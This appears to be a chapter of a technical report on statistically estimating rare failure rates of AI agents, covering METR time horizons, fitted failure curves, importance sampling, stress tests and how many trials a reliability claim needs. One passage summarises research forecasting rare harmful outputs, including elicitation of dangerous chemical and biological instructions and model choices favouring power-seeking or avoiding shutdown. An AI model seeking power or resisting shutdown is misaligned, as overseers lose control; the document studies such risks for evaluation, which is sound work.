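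The company can estimate the share of errors the clerk catches by planting known errors. If the clerk catches 16 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 80%, so 40 rejected invoices correspond to an estimated 50 errors. With only 20 planted errors, the detection rate could be from 56% to 94%, which gives a total of 42 to 71 errors. The planted errors also need to be as hard to spot as real ones. The estimate covers only errors that reached the clerk and assumes that all 40 rejections were justified.

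Looking harder for failures can make a system seem worse, and the two audits had this effect in the log of 118 agent failures. A company that compares failure rates from month to month should therefore check the same number of randomly chosen tasks each month and report failures found in other ways separately.

The choice of exposure measure also affects the trend. Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls. But if an agent fails on 1% of tasks and makes ten tool calls per task, an update that doubles the number of calls without preventing any failures lowers the failure rate per call from 0.1% to 0.05%. Users still see one failed task in 100. For users who care about finished work, failures per task are the better measure.

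Finally, users change the operational profile after they see failures. An office that knows about System A's weakness will stop sending it foreign-currency invoices. The recorded failure rate then drops to zero although the system hasn't changed, and it rises again when a new employee who hasn't heard about the problem sends some.

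## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A clerk who checks 3,000 invoices and finds no errors has good evidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is below 1 in 10,000. To support a much lower figure without many more checks, an assessor has to infer it from something easier to measure. Researchers have tried to infer failure rates from task lengths, the chance of failure on individual inputs, and samples that contain more troublesome inputs than real use does. These methods all need fewer trials because they make assumptions about untested cases.

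### Time horizons

METR, a research organization in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, describes agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. Skilled people attempt a set of software tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of each task. An agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate:

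$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long a task takes a human, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is $h$, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Its 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. Both horizons measure task difficulty, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. These estimates are uncertain, often by a factor of two in either direction. For example, excluding the publicly available tasks lowers the 50% horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

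METR last added a model to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026. The model was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. At the same time, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When it released those tasks in January, METR (2026) had already noted that relatively few of them were too hard for the newest models.

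### From ten hours to one minute

Long tasks produce plenty of failures, so a curve fitted to them might predict the failure rate on short ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest such curve. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute:

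$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord suggested that this might happen because long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any one of them ruins the attempt. Under this model, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

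In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, which adds a parameter $k$ for how the risk changes with length:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. If $k = 1$, the risk per minute is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and all were below 1.

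Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours. The constant-risk curve needs no other information, and implies an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 13 minutes. The other two curves also need the 80% horizon, which is two hours in this example:

| Curve | Failures on a one-minute task | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.12% | 8.7 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Logistic | 0.40% | 2.9 minutes | 12 seconds |
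| Weibull | 0.76% | 1.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves agree exactly at two and ten hours, but the Weibull curve predicts almost twice as many failures on a one-minute task. They can differ more when fitted to a whole set of results. Ord reports a case where the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic curve's, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

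METR tested about a dozen curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best. The Weibull and ordinary logistic curves performed similarly to each other and were close behind. The data therefore give little reason to choose between curves whose estimates for routine work differ by a factor of two or more.

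### Lapses on very short tasks

All three curves approach a success rate of 100% as tasks get shorter, but an agent may have a fixed chance of failing any task, however short, for example by misreading an instruction or putting its answer in the wrong format. If it fails 0.5% of all tasks this way, the failure rate predicted by the logistic curve for a one-minute task rises from 0.40% to 0.90%. The agent then has no 99.9% horizon, because it never succeeds more than 99.5% of the time.

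METR tried a curve with this ceiling because research suggested that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. This curve did about as well on the held-out tasks as the ordinary logistic curve, so the data neither establish nor rule out a ceiling.

METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. A few such failures have a large effect on the fitted curve, because a logistic curve gives them a probability near zero. To measure this, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could fall more steeply.

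Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, letting difficulty rise with task length along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve predicted held-out results better than the line did. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 2-minute task was hardly easier for the models than a 30-minute one.

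For the agent with the ten-hour horizon, the odds of failure on the ordinary logistic curve fall by a factor of ten as tasks shorten from 30 minutes to 2 minutes. If the odds stay flat over that range and follow the same slope elsewhere, the agent fails a one-minute task about 4% of the time instead of 0.40%. This calculation assumes that the shape estimated from all 26 models also holds for one this capable.

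Other errors make the curves too pessimistic. METR estimates that one person's time on a task is within a factor of three of the true length only about 80% of the time. Some tasks recorded as short are really long, and failures on those make an agent seem worse at short tasks than it is. METR thinks correcting for this might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though it says the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

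Direct tests would be better, but METR's group of very short tasks contains only 66. By the zero-failure rule, a perfect record on 66 tasks would leave a failure rate of up to 4.4% plausible. To rule out the logistic prediction of 0.40%, a tester would need to see an agent complete about 750 different one-minute tasks without a failure. An agent whose true failure rate was the constant-risk figure of 0.12% would pass that test only 42% of the time.

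### Why METR doesn't report 99% horizons

METR gives similar reasons for not reporting time horizons at 99% reliability. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, almost the same as the 299 failure-free tests needed to support a failure rate below 1%. If the tasks aren't diverse and realistic, the test may leave out the kind that the agent would fail in use.

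The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible because of mistakes in the task or its grading, every agent's success rate would level off at 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

Even the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted logistic curve as the 50% horizon. The curve has only two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can make it shallower and lower the 80% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at 50% and 80%. That may be right, but an office can't use the growth trend to work out how often an agent fails today.

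### Whether a short task resembles the start of a long one

Task length is also a loose measure of difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A curve of success rate against task length averages over all three groups.

This averaging can make a constant risk look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks and 62% of two-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, it would complete only 56% of two-hour tasks, the square of 75%. The actual rate is higher because most of the agent's failures occur on the difficult half. An analyst who looked only at these averages might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

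In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a logistic curve with $\beta$ of at most 1 can always arise this way. The falling risk that Hamilton and Ord inferred from such curves may therefore reflect differences between tasks. Repeated runs provide a better test. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does, even when some tasks are much harder than others.

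In METR's newer data, the typical model succeeded on both of two runs of a task as often as on one run of a task about 1.6 times as long. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the second task would be twice as long. The lower figure suggests that risk rises during a task, or that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. The evidence is mixed. Zhao could reject a constant or falling risk for five leading models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis also assumes that repeated runs are independent given the task and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. METR's data can't confirm either assumption.

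Zhao also has to assume that a one-minute task is as risky as the first minute of a longer one, which the paper calls a prefix assumption. METR's data can't be used to test this because each task comes in only one length. Zhao proposes cutting the same tasks off at several points and running each version repeatedly. An office could similarly compare an agent's results on one invoice, ten and a hundred, provided that these are parts of one job.

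### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone inputs

A tester can learn something about a language model's chance of failing on an input even when the model doesn't fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast harmful behaviour that a small test would miss. They call the chance that an input produces the behaviour the input's elicitation probability. This is $q(d)$ in the formula for $p$, with the behaviour counted as the failure.

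A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One pass through the model is therefore enough to calculate that an input has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular output, which direct sampling would almost never reveal.

With a million users, the inputs that matter most may be ones too unusual to appear in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad these are from the worst inputs in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one input in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the transformed score

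$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln Q(n))$$

rises in a straight line with $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 inputs. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Between these two points, the exponent of ten goes from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third each time $n$ grows tenfold:

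| Input | Exponent of ten | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| Worst in 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| Worst in 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| Worst in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |

The worst of 100,000 inputs would have about a 1.7% chance of causing the failure each time someone used it, although none of the 1,000 test inputs had a chance much above 0.01%.

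Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from as few as 100 of them, and compared these with results for up to 90,000 others. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors:

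| What they forecast | Typical error from the highest ten scores | Typical error from the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance that at least one answer is harmful (from 1,000 requests) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

The forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and missed by more than that the other 28%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A tendency to overestimate is the safer error in a safety assessment, but a factor of 50 is the difference between an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks and one that fails once in 50,000.

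The method did better on less hostile material. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 instructions, each describing a job and a personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of five percentage points. The error was 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when someone would need a forecast.

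Applying this to routine work is harder because there are usually many ways to fail. If the answer is a single invoice number, a tester can read the probability of the right one from the model and subtract it from 1. If the model reasons at length first, the probability depends on the reasoning, so the tester has to sample many answers per input. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment with at least 100 answers per request. At that rate, testing 1,000 inputs takes at least 100,000 answers. If a tester instead sampled one answer for each of 100,000 different inputs and none failed, the results would support a failure rate below 3 in 100,000 without extrapolation.

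All these forecasts assume that the tail continues the same way beyond the inputs tested. If the foreign-currency invoices that System A fails on make up 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will include none of them about 90% of the time. The ten highest scores then all come from domestic invoices and don't reflect the problem. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set can be too small to capture the tail. They also drew their test and later inputs from the same source, and never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude.

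### Sampling where failures are likelier

Testers who suspect that certain inputs cause most of the failures can test more of those and correct for it afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If inputs occur in use with probability $P(d)$, and the tester draws them with probability $R(d)$ instead, the average of

$$\frac{P(d)}{R(d)} \times (\text{1 for a failure, 0 for a success})$$

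over all the tests is an unbiased estimate of $p$. A failure on an input that is 50 times as common in the test as in use counts for a fiftieth of a failure. $R(d)$ must not be zero for any input that can occur and fail.

Suppose 1% of an office's invoices are handwritten and the rest are printed. A tester runs 1,000 of each and finds 50 failures among the handwritten ones and none among the printed ones. Handwritten invoices have a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is

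$$\hat p = \frac{50 \times 0.02}{2{,}000} = 0.05\%$$

In a random sample of 2,000 invoices, the tester would have expected only one failure. If printed invoices never fail, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 14% of its value. Random sampling would need about 105,000 invoices to be as precise.

But a thousand printed invoices without a failure still leave a failure rate of up to 0.3% plausible for that group, six times the overall estimate. If the tester had spent all 2,000 runs on random invoices and found one failure, the upper bound on $p$ would have been lower, at 0.24%. Importance sampling gives a precise figure for the failures the tester already suspects, but it can't raise the reliability floor much without separate evidence that the other inputs are safe.

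Concentrating the sample too heavily makes the estimate unstable. If only 1% of the 2,000 tests were on printed invoices, each of those 20 tests would have a weight of 99. A single failure among them would raise the estimate by almost five percentage points, but if none failed, they would add nothing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. If the altered distribution rarely produces some failures that occur in use, the estimate can have a very high variance or collapse to zero, even though the altered distribution produces more failures overall.

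### Easy problems with a few bad numbers

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to school mathematics. They tested three small models on nine problem templates in the style of GSM8K, each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers.

Most failures came from a few of the values used to fill in the question templates. On a template about a juggler, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, made 82% of its errors when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. On another, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 86% of its errors when a recipe called for one cup of water, because it converted the cup into teaspoons although the problem didn't ask for that. On a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its errors when one of the numbers was 35, and it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

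Nobody would have guessed these values, so Kim and colleagues used a program to search for them. It starts with random problems, records which names and numbers occur in the failures, and makes those names and numbers more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it uses the resulting distribution for importance sampling. The program still draws at least 10% of the problems from the original distribution to prevent enormous weights.

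In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer problems than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. The reduction was typically between two and ten times, and on one template there was hardly any for Gemini. The estimates still separated models that an ordinary test would have ranked as equal. For example, on one template, gpt-oss failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen 0.061%.

Kim and colleagues had each model answer a problem several times and counted a failure only when the majority answer was wrong, so these figures don't describe single answers. Majority voting removes most of the random errors and leaves the systematic ones. The 156-fold efficiency gain came with 16 answers per problem, and there was almost no gain with four answers on the same template. The method therefore works well for System A, whose failures have a common cause, but poorly for System B, which fails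 at random.

They checked their assumption that failures cluster by running every combination in a template and calculating the true failure rate. Their 99% confidence intervals contained this rate about 99% of the time. Real invoices don't come from a template with a handful of blanks, so a tester can't list them all or be sure that the search has found every cluster.

### Rare outputs of language models

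Earlier work on importance sampling for language models tried to estimate much lower probabilities in much simpler systems. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied three tiny models, with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token after a random input. Wu and Hilton selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true values by running each model on about four billion random inputs of each of eight kinds, while the methods they were testing could use only about 65,000 inputs.

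Two of their methods used importance sampling. One treated input tokens as independent, estimated how much each made the rare output more likely, and sampled those with a larger effect more often. The other changed an input one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that made the output more likely, so it could find tokens that have this effect only in combination. The independent method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

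Wu and Hilton also tried a method that does not search for failing inputs. They recorded the model's final internal state on each of $n$ ordinary inputs, split each state into two parts, and recombined the parts in all $n^2$ ways. With 65,000 inputs, this yields about four billion artificial states, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the real ones did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling, and could still be useful where no search can find a failing input.

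Their scores also relied on information that a tester wouldn't have in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, which their error measure can't handle, so they adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced that measure with one that accepts zeros. They confirmed that importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest outputs and then returns zero. They also found that recombining states tends to overestimate probabilities, because the two parts aren't really independent.

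Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the last. The program starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until some produce it. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step. This method was often more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it erred toward overestimates. The new method also depends on a fitted distribution of internal states, so its estimates are biased if that distribution is wrong.

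Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their tests, which used single tokens and random strings, are far from an agent's work. Later methods estimate the chance that a whole answer goes wrong. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has the original model generate many answers at once and periodically shifts computation to the unfinished ones that seem more likely to end in the failure. The method uses the model's internal states to choose these answers and doesn't require training a second model to produce failures. In tests on safety-related tasks with small and large models, it was more efficient than ordinary sampling.

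The method still needs an early sign of whether an answer will fail. Such a sign is plausible when a model starts to comply with a request it should refuse, but there may be none before an agent miscopies one digit of an account number.

### Stress tests

Hardware engineers often measure low failure rates by making components fail sooner. In accelerated testing, they run electronics at high temperature and calculate how long the same parts would last in normal use. For failures that come from a chemical reaction, the Arrhenius equation supplies the conversion:

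$$\text{acceleration} = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k_B}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

$E$ is the energy needed to start the reaction, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvins. With an energy of 0.7 electronvolts, parts age about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so 1,000 hours in the oven represent almost nine years of use. If the energy is 0.6 electronvolts, the factor is only 42. Engineers can estimate the energy by testing at several temperatures, but they have to make sure the heat doesn't cause new kinds of failure.

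Pan and colleagues include accelerated testing among the methods that carry over to AI. For an AI system, the stress comes from altered prompts, injected errors or misleading content instead of heat. These tests expose weaknesses well, but no equation converts the failure rate on prompts full of typing errors into the rate on ordinary prompts. An agent that fails 10% of garbled requests might fail 1% of normal requests or almost none.

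Using the system more often does carry over, since 1,000 copies of an agent can get through a year's invoices in hours. A stress test also gives a usable failure rate if the stress occurs in real use and the tester knows how often. Suppose tools return an error in one run out of 500, and the agent mishandles 3% of those runs. Tool errors then cause failures in 0.006% of all runs. The tester can measure the 3% by injecting errors into every test run, as long as the injected errors resemble real ones. This is importance sampling again, and the weight is the one-in-500 error frequency taken from the logs.

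The time-horizon curve is similar to an accelerated test, with task length as the stress. METR gives agents tasks long enough to make failures common, and applying the fitted curve to a one-minute task is like converting the failure rate from an accelerated test back to normal conditions. An engineer who doubts that conversion for an electronic component can test the same component at another temperature. Agents have had no comparable test, because METR's long and short tasks are different tasks.

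## How many trials a claim about an agent needs

Suppose the developer of a customer-service agent wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 routine refund requests. The developer needs 2,995 tasks without a failure, according to the zero-failure formula. The formula applies if the tasks are independent draws from real requests, the grader is always right, and the agent behaves the same way in tests as with customers. All of these assumptions are false to some degree for agents and their tests, and most of the corrections increase the number of tasks needed.

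For this claim, a run fails if the agent refunds the wrong amount, grants a refund the shop's policy forbids, refuses one the policy allows, or leaves the request unfinished. A request is routine if the policy clearly settles it, which excludes cases such as suspected fraud.

The claim applies to one model in one harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks to find out which rankings would hold up under different test conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, rankings of complete agents scored at least 0.935. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because changing the harness can change which model does best. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the scores for model rankings by at most 0.097. Failure rates are different from rankings, but the same caution applies, so 2,995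 refunds in one harness are weak evidence about the same model in another.

### Allowing for a few failures

As explained earlier, a test that allows a few failures is longer but less likely to reject a good agent:

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing if the agent fails 1 in 5,000 | Chance of passing if it fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 75% | 92% |
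| 2 | about 6,290 | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 93% | 99% |

An agent that fails once in 5,000 requests is five times better than a claimed rate of one in 1,000, but it has only slightly more than an even chance of passing the shortest test, which allows no failures. Allowing two failures roughly doubles the number of tasks and raises the chance of passing to 87%. If the developer edits the prompt after one of those failures, the earlier runs no longer count in full as evidence for the claim.

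### Several runs of the same task

Instead of writing thousands of tasks, a developer might write a few hundred and run each of them several times. How much the extra runs are worth depends on the correlation $\rho$ between two runs of the same task. If $\rho$ is 0, they are no more alike than runs of different tasks. If it is 1, they always have the same outcome. With $T$ tasks and $K$ runs of each, the effective sample size is

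$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{TK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. The Princeton study described earlier ran 26 airline tasks five times each. If $\rho$ is 0.5, those 130 runs count as about 43 independent trials, and an agent that passed all 130 would have an upper bound of 6.7% on its failure rate.

As $K$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $T/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the 26 tasks count for at most 52 independent trials, however often the tester runs them. The refund claim would need at least 1,498 different tasks.

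The formula is only rough when failures are few. It describes the variance of an average score, whereas a zero-failure test depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all. Two agents with the same failure rate and the same $\rho$ can have different chances of passing such a test. Suppose both fail once in 1,000 runs on average, with $\rho = 0.5$. The first fails half the time on 0.2% of tasks and never on the rest. The second always fails on 0.05% of tasks and has a 0.05% chance of failing each run of the others. With five runs per task, a tester needs about 1,550 tasks to rule out the first agent and about 1,000 to rule out the second. The formula gives about 1,800 for both, so it overestimates the number of tasks needed in these cases.

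A bigger problem is that nobody knows $\rho$. If every run passes, the results can't be used to estimate it. An estimate from harder tasks may not apply, because rare failures on easy requests can have different causes. The cautious choice is to set $\rho$ to 1 and count each task once.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the model's answers. Repeated answers reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, answering each question twice cuts the total variance by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. In one example, setting it to zero makes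 the model either always right or always wrong on each question, which triples the variance from the choice of questions.

Whether this matters depends on which kind of accuracy the tester wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. With enough repeated runs, a tester can measure benchmark accuracy to any desired precision. The refund claim is about generalized accuracy because it covers requests that customers haven't made yet, so testing it requires many different tasks.

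### Tasks from the same template

Different tasks can also be correlated if they share a source. A developer with too few real requests might write 300 templates and fill each one with ten sets of names, dates and amounts.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with the GSM-Symbolic problems from the section on easy questions. A small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each test had 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when each test had ten problems from each of ten templates. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. If it were as high for refund requests, 3,000 tasks from 300 templates would be equivalent to only about 390 independent tasks, and a perfect record would support a failure rate below 0.76% rather than below 0.1%. The actual reduction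 would probably be smaller, because Qiu averaged 16 attempts per problem. Averaging removes most of the random variation between runs, so the correlation between single runs would be lower.

Tasks from the same source can also be almost unrelated. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software repairs from 12 projects, and the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.037. Even a correlation this small can matter when the groups are large. If a developer took 250 refund requests from each of 12 shops, a correlation of 0.037 would give a design effect of 10.2, so the 3,000 requests would count as only about 290 independent ones.

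The tester can plan for this with results from earlier agents. Using ten earlier agents' results on SWE-bench, Qiu predicted to within 3% how much a typical new agent's score would vary when the 40 test tasks came from two, four or eight projects. The predictions were less reliable for individual agents, whose correlations mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. On the mathematics problems, the textbook formula underestimated the increase in the standard deviation by 13% to 21%, because it doesn't account for the limited number of templates available.

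Estimating the correlation from the new test alone works badly if the test's tasks come from few sources. One common method is to resample whole projects. With 40 tasks from two projects, Qiu found that the 95% intervals from this method contained the true score only 53% of the time. With a single project, they never contained it, because there was nothing to resample.

### Error bars when nearly every run passes

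For questions that come in groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula:

$$SE = \sqrt{SE_0^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{i\ne j}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

Here $SE_0$ is the standard error for independent questions, $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score over all $n$ questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times $SE_0$, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

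This correction fails when every run passes, which is the case that matters for the refund claim. Each score then equals the average, so every term in the formula is zero and the interval has no width, as if the test had proved that the agent never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Under this theorem, averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. The researchers simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the CLT contained it 92.5% of the time. Clustered versions of these intervals also failed in small samples.

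Bowyer and Miller disagree less than the title suggests, since both accept the bell-curve approximation for thousands of ordinary questions. But when the failure rate is low, even thousands of tasks can be too few, because the approximation's accuracy depends on the number of failures. With one failure in 4,742 tasks, it gives an upper bound of about 0.056% on the failure rate, while the exact bound is 0.1%.

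As replacements, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, an approximation that accounts for the skew near 0% and 100%. They consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. For the refund claim, the Bayesian calculation requires 2,994 tasks without a failure, one fewer than the exact method. A one-sided Wilson bound would require only 2,703, but an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass that test 6.7% of the time instead of 5%. Bowyer and colleagues mostly simulated success rates far from 100%, where the Wilson interval does well. The exact method is the better choice for a reliability claim, because a bound that is slightly too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

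### Errors by the grader

If the grader misses 10% of failures, an agent that fails on 0.1% of requests appears to fail on 0.09%. The tester then needs about 3,330 clean runs (2,995/0.9). Missed failures therefore add little to the test's length, provided the tester knows what share of failures the grader misses.

False alarms have a much larger effect. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of good runs will flag about 30 of a perfect agent's 2,995 runs. An agent that just meets the target would have only about three real failures in that many runs, so the raw count of flagged runs can't show whether an agent meets it. Having a person recheck every flagged run solves this. At five minutes each, rechecking 33 flagged runs takes less than three hours, while checking all 2,995 would take about 250.

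Rechecking flagged runs doesn't reveal the failures that the grader missed. To estimate how often it misses them, the tester can plant realistic mistakes in good runs and have the grader check them. If the grader catches all 29 of 29 planted failures, its miss rate is below 10% at 95% confidence. The tester now relies on two uncertain claims, one about the grader and one about the agent. For 95% confidence in both together, each can have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which takes 36 planted failures, all caught, and about 4,100 clean runs of the agent.

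A high rate of agreement between the grader and people can't replace this check. If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect human checker 99.9% of the time and catches no failures. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that high agreement can also mislead in comparisons between systems. With many common measures of agreement for numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when the language model used as a grader agreed almost perfectly with people.

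Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, a method that corrects a judge's scores with a smaller set of human ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{average judge score} + \text{average of (human score − judge score)}$$

where the first average covers all runs and the second covers only those that a person has also graded. This works well when mistakes are common enough to turn up in the human sample. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but for the refund claim even 300 would usually be too few. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, a random sample of 300 contains a failure only 26% of the time, so it usually can't show whether the judge misses failures. Planted failures provide this information with much less work.

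### Ten types of request

The reliability floor is the agent's reliability on its worst type of routine request, so the developer needs a bound for each type. If ten types are equally common, an agent that meets the overall target could still fail on nearly 1% of requests of one type.

How many tasks this takes depends on how the shop will use the results. If the shop will use the agent only if all ten types pass, 2,995 clean tasks per type are enough. An agent with even one bad type has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, because it has to pass the test for that type.

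More often, a shop will want to hand over the types that pass and keep the others for its staff. Then the risks add up. If the agent just missed the target on all ten types, at least one type would still pass by luck about 40% of the time. To keep this risk at 5%, the tester can require 99.5% confidence for each type:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/10)}{\ln(0.999)} \approx 5{,}300$$

The total is about 53,000 tasks. A developer who publishes ten separate floors and wants 95% confidence that all of them hold needs the same number.

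Statistical models can reduce the number of trials needed by pooling evidence across similar task types. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe one such method, HiBayES, which treats groups of questions as related and moves each group's estimate towards those of the others. The estimate for a type with only 500 clean tasks can then also use results from nine other types with good records. This is reasonable if the types are alike. But if the agent mishandles one type for a reason specific to it, as System A does with foreign-currency invoices, the pooled estimate for that type will be too optimistic.

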